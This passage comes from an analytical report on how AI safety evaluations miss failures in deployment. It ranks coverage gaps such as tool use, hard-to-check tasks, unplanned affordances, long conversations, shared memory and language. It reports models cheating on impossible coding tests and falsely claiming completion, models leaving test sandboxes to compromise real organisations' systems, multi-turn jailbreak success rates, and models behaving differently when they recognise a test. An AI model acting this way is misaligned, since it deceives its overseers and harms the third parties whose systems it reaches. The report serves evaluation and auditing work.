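| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Someone choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro would pick a different model depending on which column they used. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also switch order, but this could be chance. With only about 97 conversations per model, the 8.5-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 11 points.

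Some of the increase may come from more attempts. The conversations averaged 4.8 prompts. If each prompt had an independent 3.6% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6, at least one would succeed in 16.1% of conversations, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 12.3%, half the observed rate, so the accumulated context probably made that model more vulnerable. Nova Micro resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, which extra attempts can't explain. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in more than length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

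Changing a single setting, turning on reasoning, also cut the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco found no such difference between configurations in any public benchmark or model documentation it reviewed. Cisco recommends manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models.

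These failure rates were measured under deliberate attack, without the extra safeguards that companies usually add to a product. They are most relevant to an assistant that strangers can write to, such as the email assistant. But conversations of about five prompts reveal little about a week-long job, in which the assistant mostly reads its own notes and mistakes.

### Work that is hard to check

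If the assistant reports that it has moved every customer record, an employee can check by counting them. It is much harder to tell whether the assistant's summary of 3,000 customer complaints is fair. An unfair summary is likely to go unnoticed, which raises m.

The clearest measurements come from tasks that evaluators know to be impossible, because any claim of success on them is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. When nobody knows the right answer, the same conduct could go undetected. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, most of which is possible.

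Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a researcher's first-hand impressions, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher describes sloppy work, exaggerated claims about results, and nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The researcher acknowledges often using models for hard-to-check tasks, which probably makes these faults more common or more visible. The post gives no failure rate, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond impossible tasks.

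Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to find. AI systems make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In one of their examples, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most fields, later results expose mistakes, but a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake in its safety assessment.

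More reviewers would help, but human reviewers are expensive and automated ones make systematic errors. An AI judge may pass a response that contains harmful information because the response also includes a warning. Business Standard reports that when Anthropic tested a model's judgement of AI safety research proposals in August 2026, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, which would make it a poor substitute for them.

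A test can score a model wrongly even when the model's behavior is easy to observe. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals as correct, but it would leave people in a crisis without help. Anthropic therefore recommends that specialists help decide what a good response is, and that evaluations measure needless refusals as well as harmful compliance.

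For the email assistant, the developer could plant known facts in otherwise realistic work. For example, it might write 40 complaints about a dangerous product, scatter them among the 3,000 emails, and check whether the summary mentions the danger. It could also compare the assistant's account of its week with the log of commands it ran. Planted facts make only part of a hard task checkable, so a good result is only indirect evidence about the rest of the summary.

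### Affordances that nobody planned for

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models had left an isolated test environment and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the first three cases it found, each at a different organisation. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

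In both companies' tests, a model could do something the evaluators believed they had prevented. They accidentally learned how it would behave in an open exercise when they meant to test it in a closed one. A list of settings based on the intended tools would have missed this case, so a developer should also test settings in which a restriction has failed.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of the risk. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of the 141,006 in its initial review, or about four per 100,000. Four of the six affected the same organisation. But most of the 141,006 runs may never have offered a model a real target, and one faulty environment can produce several incidents. A developer who wants to know what a model does when a restriction fails needs the incident rate among runs in which one did fail.

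The three models involved behaved differently. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live but continued. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet, but took a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. These few runs don't establish that newer models are safer. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, so the multiplier for unnoticed failures should be well above 1 for this gap.

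Anthropic later tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, whereas Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation is therefore safe only if it can reliably recognise reality, so tests need to measure how often it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

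The response to the incidents may open another coverage gap. Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying it has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. The pause is a sensible precaution, but while it lasts, evaluators have fewer results for models that people will use with internet access. A simulated internet would help if the model couldn't tell it from the real one.

High-stakes behaviour is similarly hard to test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely test a model where it could cause serious harm. Evaluators have to simulate the danger, and the model may recognise the simulation. In the ranking rule, c already accounts for the harm a failure would do, but u may also change as the stakes rise. A developer could test this by keeping the task the same and raising the apparent stakes in steps, from a test database to a copy of the firm's live records.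 If the failure rate changes, results from low-stakes work will be a poor guide to high-stakes work.

### Memory and language

An assistant with memory can carry a failure from one session into the next. Suppose it wrongly notes on Monday that the old backups are no longer needed, and 200 later sessions read that note. The harm from Monday's error is then the total damage across all 200. If several employees share the memory, the person harmed may never have seen the conversation that caused the problem.

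No number of tests that begin with an empty memory can reveal failures across sessions. In the benchmark audit, CURATe measures whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user over a long interaction, but in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, user details last for only one episode. To test for these failures, the developer has to score sessions in pairs, where the assistant could save a false or outdated note in the first session and the note would mislead it in the second. Each pair counts as one test, so 300 sessions provide only 150 tests.

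Changing the language changes the input but not the task. The Swahili experiment by Feng and colleagues tested only a monitor, so it doesn't show whether a model itself behaves worse in an unfamiliar language. For the email assistant, the consequences also depend on who reads the output. A Portuguese customer would notice a rude or confused reply at once, but an English-speaking supervisor might not notice that the assistant had promised a refund.

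The developer can cheaply translate the tests it already has and compare the failure rates. Because the task stays the same, a difference would suggest that the language is the cause. A sample of real Portuguese emails would be better for testing situations that arise only among Portuguese customers, such as a question about local law, because translated tests won't include them.

### Whether an assessment would catch a misaligned model

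The failures described so far are ones that a test can provoke. But a model with harmful aims might avoid failing whenever it suspected it was being tested. In July 2026, the AI safety researcher Alexa Pan asked how likely companies' assessments would be to catch a misaligned model, which determines how much a clean assessment should reassure anyone.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned before anyone assesses it, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would catch 75% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.7%:

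0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 0.027.

If it would catch only 10% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to 9.1%. The two assessments could produce identical reports.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training models to be misaligned and seeing whether auditors catch them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 Anthropic study, did this with models trained to sabotage the company overtly. Its result is useful evidence that the audits work against a model that doesn't hide its sabotage, but a model that concealed its aims would be harder to catch. The number of trained models also limits what such a study can establish. If auditors caught ten out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, even for models of the same kind.

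The companies rely on more than one assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It concludes that severe, undetected pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment itself. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

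Combining them is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. In the example above, four independent assessments that each catch 75% of misaligned models would lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.04%. If all four have the same blind spot, the chance falls only to 2.7%, the same as with one assessment. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem with related safety results. Anthropic's four arguments draw on different kinds of evidence, which should make them less dependent on one another than four sets of tests would be, though how much less is a matter of judgement.

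The Risk Report makes a different argument about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is the greater concern for coverage. It estimates that the expected harm is low and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. So the company's case depends on safeguards working in settings where tests missed a problem, not on having tested every setting.

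Outsiders have checked parts of the case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report generally represents its evidence clearly but needs more analysis in places. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none. AISI calls this encouraging initial evidence, but notes that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success.

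More recent models make the results harder to interpret. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this but objects that it offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The awareness could make the model behave better, worse or just differently.

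One crude response is to discard the affected transcripts. If 1,000 transcripts contained no failures and the developer kept only the unaffected 57%, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 0.3% to 0.5%. But the discarded transcripts may include most of the dramatic temptations, since those are the easiest to recognise as tests. The new bound would then mainly cover ordinary work, leaving the developer with hardly any evidence about the situations that most need testing.

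### A ranking, and who would dispute it

The table ranks the gaps for an assistant with access to a firm's systems. The entries are judgements informed by the evidence, not measurements. High stakes have no row because the rule already includes how bad a failure would be in every other gap.

| Gap | Share of work | Failure rate left open | Cost of a failure | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
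| 1. Chat to tools and a new scaffold | nearly all | high | high | moderate |
| 2. Checkable to hard-to-check tasks | large | high | moderate to high | high |
| 3. Planned to unplanned affordances | small | very high | very high | high |
| 4. Short exchanges to long conversations and jobs | large | high under attack, otherwise uncertain | moderate | moderate |
| 5. Single sessions to shared memory | depends on the product | very high if every test starts afresh | moderate, but repeated | high |
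| 6. One language to others | depends on the customers | moderate | usually low | depends on who reads the output |

Tool use comes first because it affects nearly everything the assistant does at the firm, and because several studies have measured failures that chat tests didn't predict. This gap should move down the list as the developer gets more clean results with the actual tools. For Alt's closed models, it might already belong lower, at least for household robots.

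The order of the next two gaps depends on how one weighs frequent, moderate harm against rare disasters. Someone who expects AI systems to take over much of AI safety research, a possibility Bowkis and colleagues discuss, might put hard-to-check tasks first, because an unnoticed error there could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Someone more worried about a model seizing a rare opportunity would put unplanned affordances first. The rule also puts them first if c is large enough, however small s is. But c is so uncertain for a catastrophe that the result would mostly depend on the value someone chose. A developer may prefer to require a minimum number of tests for irreversible harms and use the rule to allocate the rest.

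Security researchers would probably rank long conversations higher. Cisco's team argues that real attackers adapt after a refusal, and the share of ordinary use is the wrong measure of exposure to such attackers. For a public chatbot without tools, long conversations would be the most important gap on any reading of the evidence, and language would also rank higher. The calculation with 4.8 prompts is a reason for some caution, since repeated attempts alone could account for much of the increase in certain models.

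A more basic objection is that every u in the table comes from tests. Anyone who thinks capable models recognise most tests would spend the budget on more realistic environments before closing any particular gap. The developer could see how much this matters by calculating the ranking twice, once from all its tests and once from only those that the assistant identified as tests no more often than it did real work. If hardly any high-stakes tests remain in the second calculation, the developer should rebuild the high-stakes tests first.
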